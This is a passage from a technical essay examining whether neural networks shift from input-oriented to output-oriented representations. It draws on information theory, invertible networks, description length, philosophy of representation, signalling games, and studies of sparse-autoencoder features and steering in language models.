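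| Detector that needs two bits to be on | 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 2 bits |
| Detector that needs all four bits to be on | 1/16 | 0.34 bits | 4 bits |
| Trigger that any of eight four-bit patterns sets off | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Mutual information is an average over all inputs. The strictest detector is off fifteen times out of sixteen, and when it is off it excludes only one pattern, so it has the lowest average in the table. The last column gives log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is how often the unit is on. This is how many bits the unit narrows down the input by when it is on, and it rises and falls as Clancy expects. His claim is therefore easier to defend if it is about how specific a unit is. But specificity does not identify the transition, because it also falls at the triggers that Clancy expects early in image networks.

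### Networks that keep their whole input

Research on image classifiers and language models suggests that networks need not discard most of the input before the very end. A sharp drop in information about the input may therefore not be a practical marker of the transition to output-oriented representations.

In 2018 many researchers believed that image classifiers worked by gradually discarding whatever was irrelevant to the label. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a classifier that cannot discard anything until its last step. Each block splits its state into two halves, *u* and *v*, and computes

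new *u* = *v*, new *v* = *u* + *F*(*v*)

Ignoring some rearrangement of the numbers, one can undo the block by reading the old *v* from the new *u*, computing *F*(*v*) again, and subtracting it from the new *v* to recover the old *u*. *F* can be any function, including one that merges different inputs, because the network also keeps *v*. The network loses information only in the final step, which averages the result over the image and converts it into scores for 1,000 classes.

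The larger of two versions of the invertible network, with 181 million parameters, had an error rate of 24.7% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. An ordinary residual network had the same error rate with 26 million parameters. The smaller version, with 29 million parameters, had an error rate of 26.7%, compared with 25.2% for a similar network that was not fully invertible. Keeping the whole input therefore required more parameters or reduced accuracy, but it did not prevent good classification. Jacobsen and colleagues also found that, layer by layer, the network moved pictures of the same class closer together and made the classes easier to separate with a simple boundary, while keeping all the information about the input.

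Ordinary language models also seem to keep their input, although nobody designs them to be invertible. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one, all prompts produce different final states at the last token. Their theorem applies to transformers that predict text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length. It assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, that training takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps of size less than one, and that every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness.

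The proof treats the distance between the final states of two different prompts as a function of the weights. Because the components are real-analytic, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only for a set of weights that has probability zero. The first case is impossible because some weights always separate the two prompts. The proof also shows that gradient steps do not move the weights into the exceptional set. A designer could still make the final states identical, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof does not cover rounding or functions with a kink, such as ReLU.

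Nikolaou and colleagues tested for collisions by comparing the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in several models. They found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two states was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last, far above their collision threshold of one millionth. They also took the ten prompts with the most similar states, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

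They then recovered prompts from the states at all token positions of a single layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so their algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying the tokens in random order took more than an hour. Nobody has found an efficient way to recover the prompt from the state at the last position alone, although the theorem implies that this state identifies the prompt.

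The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round them. A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or about 65,500 bits at 16 bits per number. Specifying an arbitrary prompt of 10,000 tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes roughly 170,000 bits. Some prompts of that length must therefore share a last-token state, though nearly all of them would be gibberish. This limit does not apply to the states at all positions together, because their number grows with the prompt.

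If we defined the transition as the point where a model loses information about its input, it would come after the last layer, where the model's state is reduced to a single chosen token that can carry at most about 17 bits. This would be true whatever the layers had learned, since the theorem also covers untrained models with random weights.

### Usable information

Mutual information does not account for the computation needed to use information. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the original text of an encrypted message, so the encrypted version carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, even though an ordinary reader cannot use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that takes such limits into account.

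They begin with a class *V* of permitted decoders. A decoder *f* takes the value of *X* and assigns a probability to every possible value of *Y*. The remaining uncertainty about *Y* is the lowest average penalty that any decoder in the class can reach or approach:

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = inf E[−log₂ *f*(*Y* | *X*)]

Here E is the average over all cases, and inf stands for the lowest value over all *f* in *V*. The penalty is large when a decoder gives a low probability to what turns out to be the correct value. *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) is the same quantity for decoders that receive nothing and have to make one fixed guess. Usable information is the improvement on that guess:

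*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

The class must let a decoder ignore *X*, so the result is never negative. If *V* contains every possible decoder, the measure reduces to mutual information.

Unlike mutual information, usable information depends on direction and can increase through computation. *Y* may be easy to compute from *X* when *X* is hard to compute from *Y*, and decryption can turn an unreadable message into a readable one. Xu and colleagues describe this increase as a violation of the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and usable information does not have to obey it.

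Usable information is also easier to estimate from samples than mutual information, which is very difficult to estimate between large sets of continuous numbers. One can train decoders from the chosen class and measure how well they predict. Xu and colleagues proved upper limits on the error of such estimates. For linear decoders with bounded inputs and weights, the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

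### A network with four input bits

We can make the comparison exactly in a small network whose input is four independent fair bits, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Its first layer contains four numbers, (*a* or *b*), (*a* and *b*), *c* and *d*. Its output is *a* xor *b*, which is 1 if *a* and *b* differ and 0 if they match. The output unit computes this simply by subtracting the second number in layer 1 from the first.

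| Information, in bits | Input | Layer 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the whole input | 4 | 3.5 | 1 |
| About the output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| About the output, for a linear decoder | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| About bit *a* | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Layer 1 loses half a bit because it has the same values, 1 for "or" and 0 for "and", whether *a* = 1, *b* = 0 or *a* = 0, *b* = 1. When the two bits match, which happens half the time, layer 1 determines *a* exactly. When they differ, it leaves the two values of *a* equally likely, so on average it carries half a bit about *a*. The output carries no information about *a*, because *b* is equally likely to match *a* or differ from it.

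The third row assumes a linear decoder, which turns a weighted sum of the numbers into a probability. At the input, the decoder can do no better than chance because, whatever its weights, the average sum is the same over the two cases where *a* and *b* differ as over the two where they match. At layer 1, the difference between the first two numbers equals the answer, so the decoder can get arbitrarily close to certainty. Layer 1 has created one bit of linearly usable information about the output without adding any mutual information.

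With this decoder, the network has a transition: the curves cross between the input and layer 1. The input carries one usable bit about *a* and none about the output, while layer 1 carries half a bit about *a* and one bit about the output. The last row of the table is the same for a linear decoder as for an unlimited one.

In the same network, the crossing disappears if the decoder may also multiply two bits together. Since *a* xor *b* equals *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, this decoder can compute the output directly from the input. The usable information about the output is then 1 bit at every depth, and *a* is never easier to decode than the output.

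The choice of input property also matters. Bit *c* is fully available at the input and in layer 1 but absent from the output. If we compare the output with *c* instead of *a*, a linear decoder recovers both equally well at layer 1, and the output becomes easier to decode than *c* only at the last step. An experiment that uses one property to represent "the input" therefore measures only what happens to that property. Bit *c* also shows that decodable information need not affect the output, since layer 1 passes it along and nothing uses it.

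We can reduce the arbitrariness by matching the decoder to the network. Since neurons also work from weighted sums, a linear decoder measures roughly what a single neuron in the next layer could use. The transition is then the point where the output becomes easy enough to decode in one more step. The decoder is too powerful if its class includes the rest of the network, because the output is then fully usable at every layer and its curve is as flat as the one for mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also notes that usable information depends on the decoder, since a representation that encodes something very nonlinearly can have high mutual information with it but low usable information about it.

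Usable information also doesn't have to rise steadily from layer to layer. One layer could make the output easy for a linear decoder to read, and the next could scramble it before a later layer unscrambles it. The shape of the curves measured in transformers therefore reflects the decoder as well as the model.

### Information along a path

All these quantities describe whole layers or single units, while the every-path claim is about chains of connections. Information flow along such a chain is hard to define. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2019) gives a counterexample to the obvious definition, that a connection carries information about a message if its signal has positive mutual information with the message.

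Let the message *M* and a second bit *Z* be independent fair bits. One connection carries *M* xor *Z*, and another carries *Z*. Each signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever *M* is, so neither alone gives any information about *M*. A node that receives both can recover *M* exactly by taking their xor. By the obvious definition, which tests each signal separately, information about *M* disappears from the network at one step and reappears at the next.

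Venkatesh and colleagues count a connection as carrying information about *M* if its signal becomes informative once one also has the signals on *some* set of other connections at the same time step. For a connection *E*, the condition is that some such set *S* exists with

*I*(*M*; *E* | *S*) > 0

The expression on the left is *H*(*M* | *S*) − *H*(*M* | *E*, *S*), which is how much the signal on *E* reduces the uncertainty about *M* that remains once the signals on *S* are known. *S* may be empty, which covers the case where the signal on *E* is informative by itself. In the xor example, each connection passes the test if *S* contains the other. If *S* always had to contain all the other connections, no connection would pass in a network that kept a spare copy of every signal, because no single connection would add any information.

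With this definition, they prove that information about a message *M* cannot vanish and reappear. They also prove that if the signals leaving a node depend on *M*, there is at least one path to that node from the source, where *M* entered, on which every connection carries information about *M*. If no such path existed, one could separate the node from the source by a cut whose connections carry no information about *M*. The first nodes behind the cut would then send signals independent of *M*, and so would the nodes they feed, up to and including the node in question. This would contradict the assumption that its signals depend on *M*.

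In the xor example, the definition oddly counts the node that generates *Z* as a source of information about *M*, although *M* never reached that node. Venkatesh and colleagues accept this because *Z* and *M* xor *Z* are statistically alike. Each is a uniformly random bit that is independent of *M*, and together they determine *M*, so no measure based only on observing the signals could count one and not the other. Information can also end at a node or be duplicated along several connections, so the network does not conserve it.

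The theorem guarantees an unbroken path for one message, but not the change from one message to another that a transition would need. In the four-bit network, if the message is the output, *a* xor *b*, then bits *a* and *b* are each uninformative alone but together determine the message. Both therefore already carry information about the output when they leave the input, because the definition counts any signal that contributes to such information, even if the output is hard to read from that signal.

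The definition would also be difficult to apply to a large network. With 30 other connections at the same step, there are more than a billion possible sets *S*, and a layer of a language model has thousands of neurons. Even a complete calculation would not show that a path is useful, because the definition depends only on how signals vary together. A signal can pass the test without affecting the output, as bit *c* does in layer 1 if we take *c* as the message.

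### Compression is a different thing

People often describe the passage from input to output as compression, and some mathematics seems to support this. One can compute any function in two stages. The first stage groups inputs that have the same output into one class, and the second assigns each class its output. In the four-bit network, the first stage sorts the sixteen inputs into eight where *a* and *b* match and eight where they differ, and the second labels these classes 0 and 1. The signifier divide might seem to lie between the two stages, with recognition before it and response after it.

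But every function can be split in this way, including one that a network with random weights computes. The split also describes the function, not the order in which a network computes it. Jacobsen and colleagues' classifier does all its merging at the last step, while the four-bit network does a little in layer 1 and the rest at the end. Even after a network has finished merging, the result still has one description about the input ("*a* and *b* differ") and one about the output ("the output will be 1"), and both pick out the same eight cases.

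Compression and the transition can also occur separately. A first layer that converts a colour photograph to shades of grey discards much of the information, but its activity still describes the photograph. Conversely, a network that moves a robot arm might convert two coordinates of a target into two joint angles. If every target has its own pair of angles, this conversion loses no information, even though it turns a description of the target into instructions for the arm.

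A similar limit applies to Clancy's picture of the output side, in which a general command gains practical detail on its way to the muscles. A whole layer of a deterministic network cannot gain detail that the previous layer lacked. If the final position of a hand depends on exactly where a ball is, every layer must encode the ball's location, including any layer in which the decision to catch it first appears. Clancy's picture is consistent with this because other pathways supply the detail. But detailed representations of the input must then exist alongside the command, so we cannot expect a layer to contain only the decision.

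The best-known theory of compression in networks is the information bottleneck of Naftali Tishby and his colleagues. It holds that an ideal representation *T* retains as little information as possible about the input *X* while keeping what is relevant to the desired answer *Y*. In its usual form, one looks for the *T* that minimises

*I*(*X*; *T*) − *β* *I*(*T*; *Y*)

where *β* sets how much the answer matters relative to the compression. Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied the idea to deep networks in 2015. Two years later, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported seeing the effect in small networks. After an early phase of fitting the data, their networks seemed to spend most of their training compressing the input.

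Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed this in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). They found that the compression phase depended mainly on the neurons' activation function, appearing with functions that level off at both ends but not with ReLU. They also found networks that performed well on new data without compressing. The i-RevNet classifier, published the same year, also performed well even though it kept all the information about its input until the final step.

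Part of the disagreement was about measurement. In a deterministic network with continuous activations, the mutual information between the input and a layer is typically either infinite or constant. Researchers had obtained changing values by sorting activations into bins, so the values depended on the choice of bins. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues argued in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that these measurements had tracked clustering, in which inputs of the same class come to have similar representations. They added noise to the neurons, which makes mutual information finite and meaningful, and found that it fell as clusters formed. Such clustering fits what Jacobsen and colleagues saw in a network that discarded no information about the input.

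In 2025, Nikolaou and colleagues still described the idea that networks succeed by losing information as a common assumption about transformers. Their theorem counts heavily against the literal version of this idea for language models. A claim that such a model compresses its prompt must therefore refer to something other than exact mutual information, such as clustering, resistance to noise or usability. Any of these might accompany a change from input-oriented to output-oriented representations, but none is the same as that change.

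Neuroscientists trained monkeys on a task that resembles the four-bit network's. The monkeys saw a board of red and green squares and had to reach for whichever of two targets had the board's dominant colour. The red target was on the left in some trials and on the right in others, so the correct direction was the xor of the dominant colour and the arrangement of the targets, and neither predicted it alone. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area that deals with decisions, decoders identified the direction in 85% of trials, the arrangement in 59% and the colour in 57%, where guessing would give 50%. In the dorsal premotor cortex, which is further downstream towards movement, the figures were 87%, 52% and 51%.

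The researchers interpret this as an information bottleneck, because the premotor area seemed to keep the direction and little else. It also looks like the transition from input-oriented to output-oriented representations, since the coming movement describes activity there much better than the colour of the board does. But the direction was already about as easy to decode in the prefrontal area, so the two areas differ mainly because input information is lost, not because output information appears. The decoders also used only a small sample of each area's neurons at a time. Their near-chance accuracy shows that they could extract little about the colour from those neurons, but not how much the whole area contained.

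## Whether a representation is about the input or the output

Clancy's argument requires every representation to have a shorter description in terms of either the input or the output. He doesn't say how to measure the length. If we count bits, some of his examples turn out differently from what he expects.

### Counting the bits

Suppose a network can meet 1,000 situations and produce 8 behaviours. One unit is active in 20 of the situations, which have nothing obvious in common, and whenever it is active the network runs away. To describe the unit by its causes, we have to specify 20 situations out of 1,000. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose them, so this takes

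log₂ (1000 choose 20) ≈ 138 bits

Describing the unit by its effect takes only log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because we just have to name one of eight behaviours. The unit is clearly output-oriented, for the same reason Clancy gives for his neuron, which makes a network draw a curve and is active for 60,000 different inputs.

The effect of Clancy's curve detector is harder to describe than its causes because it depends on many other units. Suppose our unit's effect on the output also depends on six other units, each of which is on or off. They have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and naming a behaviour for each takes up to 64 × 3 = 192 bits. The description by causes still takes 138 bits, so it may now be shorter, which would make the unit input-oriented. With five other units, the description by effects would take at most 96 bits, and the unit would be output-oriented again. This gives some support to Clancy's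 premise about the two ends of a network, since few later computations can complicate the effect of a unit near the output. For units in the middle, both descriptions may be long.

The comparison also depends on how many situations and behaviours there are. A unit that is active in exactly one of the 1,000 situations is as specific as a detector can be, but naming that situation takes about 10 bits. If the unit always triggers the same behaviour, naming the behaviour takes only 3 bits, so the detector counts as output-oriented. When the input is rich and the output is limited, Clancy expects most of the network to lie on the input side. Classifying units by description length gives that result only if most units have effects so complicated that they take more bits to describe than what activates the units, even though naming a single output takes few bits.

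Clancy's curve-drawing neuron is a doubtful example for another reason. He places it in an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. If the reconstruction is accurate, the neuron should be active when the original picture has a curve in that place. "There is a curve here" then describes the neuron on all 60,000 inputs as briefly as "draw a curve here" does. The input and output descriptions are also about equally good for his toy robot that flees large moving things. Its wheels turn whenever the *threat* neuron is active, so "the wheels turn" describes the neuron's effect as completely as "a large thing is moving" describes its cause.

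### The choice of language

We got 138 bits by assuming that we can only list the 20 situations. Suppose instead that our language has four words for kinds of situation, "danger", "food", "shelter" and "other", and that the 20 situations are exactly the dangerous ones. "Danger" takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, one fewer than "run". The unit is now input-oriented, although nothing in the network has changed.

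The dictionary has to define "danger", and the definition takes the same 138 bits. If we count the whole definition toward this one unit, using the word saves no bits. But many units can share one definition. If 200 units respond to danger, each unit's share is about 0.7 bits, and the total of 2.7 bits is still below 3. The label we give one unit therefore depends on how many others we want to describe.

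A word rarely fits a unit exactly, and correcting even a small misfit takes many bits. Suppose "danger" covers 25 situations, including 18 of the 20 that activate the unit. Removing the 7 of those 25 that don't activate it takes about 19 bits, and adding the 2 that the word misses from the remaining 975 takes another 19. With the word itself, the total is 40 bits, much less than 138 but far more than 3, so the unit is output-oriented again.

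Algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of shortest descriptions, has a theorem that might seem to remove the dependence on language. Let *K*ₐ(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *x* in one general-purpose programming language, and *K*ᵦ(*x*) the same length in another. Then

|*K*ₐ(*x*) − *K*ᵦ(*x*)| ≤ *c*

where *c* depends on the two languages but not on *x*. It is roughly the length of a program that translates between them. For very long descriptions *c* hardly matters. But our two descriptions differ by only 135 bits, and a translator could easily be longer than that, so the theorem allows either verdict.

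Taking the language from the network itself would make it harder to tell input-oriented representations from output-oriented ones. If we had to describe causes in terms of raw pixels, "there is a curve here" would become an enormous list of pixel patterns, and Clancy would lose his clearest example of an input-oriented representation. If we could refer to neighbouring units instead, nearly every unit would have a short description of both its causes and its effects. Choosing a language in advance and applying it to every unit makes the comparison repeatable, but the result still depends on both the network and the language.

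### Behaviours that many situations share

Clancy's argument from reused behaviours gives a reason to expect units like the one with 20 causes. If many situations come to share one way of running, some units will have many causes and a single effect, and listing the causes of such a unit will often take more words than naming its effect.

However, recognition merges situations too. A cat detector has to respond to both a ginger face and a black cat seen from behind, which share few pixels. Clancy would say that these inputs belong together because both show a cat, while the situations that call for running are unrelated. But running improves the network's score in all of those situations. If training connected them to the unit for this reason, "situations in which running improves the score" describes the unit's causes quite well.

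The argument does not apply when the mapping is one-to-one. For example, a network might encipher text by moving each letter three places along the alphabet, so that C becomes F. A unit that is active only for this pair can be described as "the input is C" or "the output is F". Each description takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, and the two are equally long at every step on the letter's path. No two letters share a response, so no reuse marks the transition, yet each path is useful.

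Reuse is also only a tendency. A network may have a separate path from one situation to one response, as in a reflex. The argument therefore supports the claim that many paths pass through a unit best named after a behaviour, but it can't show that every useful path does.

### Representations that describe and direct

Philosophers distinguish representations that describe the world from representations that direct action. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) borrows Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can be either kind. When the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the list is wrong if it is an inventory, but the contents of the bag are wrong if it is a shopping list.

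Millikan calls a representation directive if its function is to guide whatever uses it to bring about what it represents. She calls it descriptive if whatever uses it can do its own job in the normal way only when the representation is true. By "function" she means, roughly, what earlier instances did that explains why the type persists.

A representation can meet both conditions. A hen's food call is directive because its function is to bring her chicks to her. It is also descriptive because it can lead to their being fed only if there is food. Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways. She thinks they include the honeybee's dance, which indicates both where the nectar is and where to fly. She also thinks they include human intentions, which direct a person's actions and shape her expectations about her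 future.

Millikan denies that a pushmi-pullyu representation is a description joined to a command, so splitting one into an input half and an output half for the sake of the crossing proof looks artificial. An animal must combine a pure description with a goal, or a pure command with facts, before it can use either, and this requires some capacity for inference. The chick needs no such capacity because the call leads straight to action. Millikan therefore considers pushmi-pullyu representations more primitive than pure descriptions or pure commands.

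If we treat a better score in training as the counterpart of survival value, her definitions apply to networks as well. The function of *run* in the toy robot is to turn the wheels, but turning them improves the robot's score only when there is danger, so *run* is both directive and descriptive. Clancy suggests asking whether a representation's value comes from the situation it recognises or the effect it causes. This can't separate the two kinds either, since under his own second premise every valuable part must do both.

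Millikan's reasoning also suggests that one-sided representations are more likely in networks that must use the same input for different purposes. A network with one fixed task can connect situations directly to responses, but a language model may have to translate a sentence or count its words, depending on the prompt. It therefore benefits more from representing facts separately from any response to them.

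### Signalling games

David Lewis's signalling games, introduced in 1969, show that successful behaviour alone can't determine what a signal means. In the simplest game, a sender sees which of two states the world is in and sends one of two signals. A receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses one of two acts. Each act suits a different state, and both players receive a payoff if the act suits the actual state. Once they have settled on a successful code, the first signal can be read as "the state is *s*₁" or "do *a*₁", and both readings fit everything the players do.

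Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, concludes that such a signal refers to a state paired with the act that suits it. The game has too little structure to make the signal an indicative, which is about the state, or an imperative, which is about the act. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) also describes the meanings that evolve in these games as apparent hybrids of the two.

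Following a suggestion by Lewis, Huttegger distinguishes indicative from imperative signals by asking which player has to deliberate. He counts any processing of information that leads to a decision as deliberation. A signal is imperative if the sender deliberates and the receiver simply acts, and indicative if the receiver has to deliberate. When vervet monkeys hear the alarm call for a snake, they stand up and look around before deciding what to do, so Huttegger suggests that the call is indicative. When they hear the leopard call, they usually run up a tree immediately, so that call looks imperative.

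He built this distinction into the game by letting each player choose whether to deliberate. To succeed in one state, the sender had to deliberate and the receiver had to act at once. The other state required the reverse. He then simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Every simulation ended with a working code and the right player deliberating in each state. In a second version, players received half the payoff for some failures to divide the work correctly. About 80% of the simulations still reached the best arrangement. In the rest, one player always deliberated and the other never did.

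In a network, the counterpart of deliberation is computation that combines a representation with other information. *Run* looks imperative because it goes straight to the wheels. *Size* looks indicative because a later neuron still has to combine it with *motion*, much like the example in which a unit's effect depended on six others. This makes the distinction between indicative and imperative a matter of degree, as Huttegger says of his own distinction.

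Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, divides earlier work into accounts based on the agents' cognitive processes and accounts based on the information messages carry. Huttegger's account is of the first kind, and Kevin Zollman's (2011) is usually placed with the second. Changing the numbers of states and signals shows how an informational account could work. In the table, all states are equally likely, every act suits the same number of states, and the receiver always chooses correctly.

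| States, signals, acts | Uncertainty about the state, given the signal | Uncertainty about the signal, given the act | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 2 | 0 bits | 1 bit | "The state is *s*" |
| 4, 2, 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | "Do *a*" |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0 bits | 0 bits | Either |

In the first row, the receiver merges the states that call for the same act, while in the second row the sender merges them before signalling. For a network, we can likewise ask whether situations that share a response merge before or after a given representation. This makes Clancy's idea about reuse precise, but it again doesn't determine whether the representation is about the input or the output when the mapping is one-to-one.

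### Tasks, intermediate results and beliefs

Several kinds of representation cast doubt on Clancy's first premise, that only the input and the output can be represented. Suppose a network receives two numbers and a symbol specifying whether to add or multiply them. A unit that is active for multiplication tracks the symbol, so it is partly about the input. But it doesn't favour any particular answer, because it changes the rule that connects the numbers to the answer. The descriptions "the symbol is ×" and "multiply" are equally short, and the unit arguably represents the task itself.

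An intermediate result may also appear in neither the input nor the output. A network that computes 3 × 4 + 5 might represent the 12, although the input contains no 12 and the output is 17. Clancy could say that the 12 is about the input because the input determines it. But in a deterministic network the input determines every internal state, including the last one before the output, so this criterion would make every representation about the input and leave none to count as about the output.

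In the philosophy of neuroscience, Ward (2026) notes that scientists regularly attribute kinds of content to brain states besides inputs and outputs, including forward models, error signals and internal tracking states. A forward model predicts the sensory consequences of a movement, so it concerns an input that the output will cause. An error signal may represent a mismatch between what the brain expected and what happened. Each of these can be assigned to the input or the output only by stretching the meaning of "input" or "output".

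Belief states are the hardest case for a division in language models. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins with equal probability. One lands heads three times in four and the other lands heads one time in four. A network sees a series of tosses and has to predict the next one. The best prediction depends only on *d*, the number of heads so far minus the number of tails:

odds that it is the heads-heavy coin = 3ᵈ to 1

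If *d* = 2, the odds are 9 to 1 that the coin is the heads-heavy one, and the probability that the next toss is heads is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. A unit that tracks this probability has at least three short descriptions: there have been two more heads than tails, the coin is probably the heads-heavy one, and the next toss will be heads with probability 0.7. The first is about the input, the second about a hidden fact, and the third about the output, but here each implies the other two. A belief state is a set of probabilities over the possible hidden states of whatever produces the input, such as the 0.9 and 0.1 here, and it summarises what past inputs imply about future ones.

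The tosses are evidence about the coin, so Clancy could treat the coin as something the input presents. But the tosses are also evidence about the next toss. When a network predicts its own next input, its output describes something that may soon be part of the input, so the two proposed categories overlap.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues found belief states in small transformers. They trained the models on sequences from processes with known hidden states, so they could calculate what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state after each sequence. A linear map from the residual stream recovered these beliefs, even for a process whose possible beliefs form a fractal pattern. Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) later argued that the attention heads of such models carry out a version of this belief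 updating that is restricted by having to process many positions in parallel.

Shai and his co-authors also found that the residual stream can distinguish beliefs that lead to the same next-token prediction but different later ones. In the repeating sequence A, B, A, C, for example, both B and C are followed by A, but different letters follow that A. A unit that distinguishes B from C can't improve the current prediction, though it may improve a later one. The unit therefore represents part of the future sequence but not the model's current output.

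### Descriptions of single features

Work on language models has treated units as two-sided for some time. Besides attention heads, a transformer layer usually has a feed-forward part, whose neurons process the vector at each position separately. In simplified form, with the constants left out, it adds

*F*(*x*) = Σ *f*(*k*ᵢ · *x*) *v*ᵢ

to the residual stream. The weights *k*ᵢ determine which vectors *x* activate neuron *i*, and *v*ᵢ is the vector that the neuron adds in proportion to its activation. Mor Geva and colleagues (2021, 2022) compared these neurons to entries in a memory, with *k*ᵢ as the key and *v*ᵢ as the value. The keys responded to patterns in the text, and many of the values promoted recognisable groups of tokens. Nothing in the formula requires the two to have the same subject.

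*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it promotes the concept of war. It takes both facts to suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

They tested how well such descriptions work for thousands of features in four models. Some were feed-forward neurons, but most came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. One kind of description summarised the texts that activated a feature most strongly. The others summarised the tokens the feature promoted, found either by applying the model's output matrix to the feature's direction or by amplifying the feature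 and recording which token scores changed.

Every description then went through two tests. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average. In the output test, a language model received three sets of texts, one generated while amplifying the feature and two while amplifying other features, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

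Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, and descriptions based on promoted tokens did better on the output test, in some cases by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combinations of the two usually did best on both tests, which suggests that neither side alone gives the full meaning of a feature. But the output test was noisy, and the output descriptions can miss features that words don't express well, such as a feature for a token's position.

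Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. They chose features for which both descriptions had passed both tests.

| How the two descriptions compared | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| About different aspects that combine into a fuller meaning | 23% |
| The output description is a more general version of the input description | 23% |
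| No clear relation | 13% |

For the 41% of features with similar descriptions, neither the input side nor the output side is likely to be much simpler to describe. The selection probably overrepresents these features, because a description that fits only one side would tend to fail a test. The 41% is therefore not an estimate for the whole model.

### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the most direct test of Clancy's premise for single features. It scores each sparse-autoencoder feature separately on its relation to the input and to the output. Both scores use a list of 20 tokens, *ℓ*, found by rescaling the feature's direction, applying the model's output matrix to it, and keeping the tokens with the highest values.

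The input score compares *ℓ* with the tokens that activate the feature. Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature was strongly active and noted the token with the highest activation in each. If *T* is the set of these tokens, then

input score = share of the tokens in *T* that are also in *ℓ*

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the feature. They then looked at the token from *ℓ* that ranked highest in the model's prediction and computed

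*P* = (1 − *r*/|*V*|) *p*

where *r* is the token's rank, *p* is its probability and |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is *P* with the feature amplified minus *P* without amplification. A high score means that amplifying the feature makes the model likely to produce a token that the feature's direction points to.

They scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in total. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Most individual features scored high on at most one of the two. For single features, this is roughly what Clancy predicted.

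Both scores were low between the two groups. Arad and colleagues suggest that features in the middle layers have intermediate roles, which would fit the label "neither". But the scores may be too narrow to detect what these features do. For example, a feature that responds to legal language in general might be most active on many different words, few of them in *ℓ*. Its input score would then be low even though the feature is about the input. Amplifying it after a neutral prompt might change the tone of the next paragraph without making any one token likely, so its output score could be low too.

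A low input score doesn't show that a feature can't be described well by its causes, either. The score only measures whether the tokens that activate the feature match those its direction points to. The feature that is active on business sentences and promotes "war" could score close to zero, although "business and competition" describes its causes well. The results therefore show that one relation between causes and effects changes, but they don't show whether the causes or the effects have the shorter description.

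A few features had both high input scores and high output scores. One in layer 18 of the smaller model was active on words such as "contact" and had an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. Amplifying it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Another, in layer 3, was active on forms of "have" and made the model produce "been". These features resemble pushmi-pullyu representations, since "the word is *contact*" and "write *lenses*" both describe what the first one does. More generally, Arad and colleagues found that features with high input scores tended to produce words that often occur next to the top token in *ℓ*.

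### What happens when a feature is amplified

The same distinction matters for steering, which means changing a model's internal activity to push its text towards a concept. A feature in layer 8 that responded to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word in the input had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its direction pointed to "hair". Amplifying it to a suitable strength changed the output more directly, making the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

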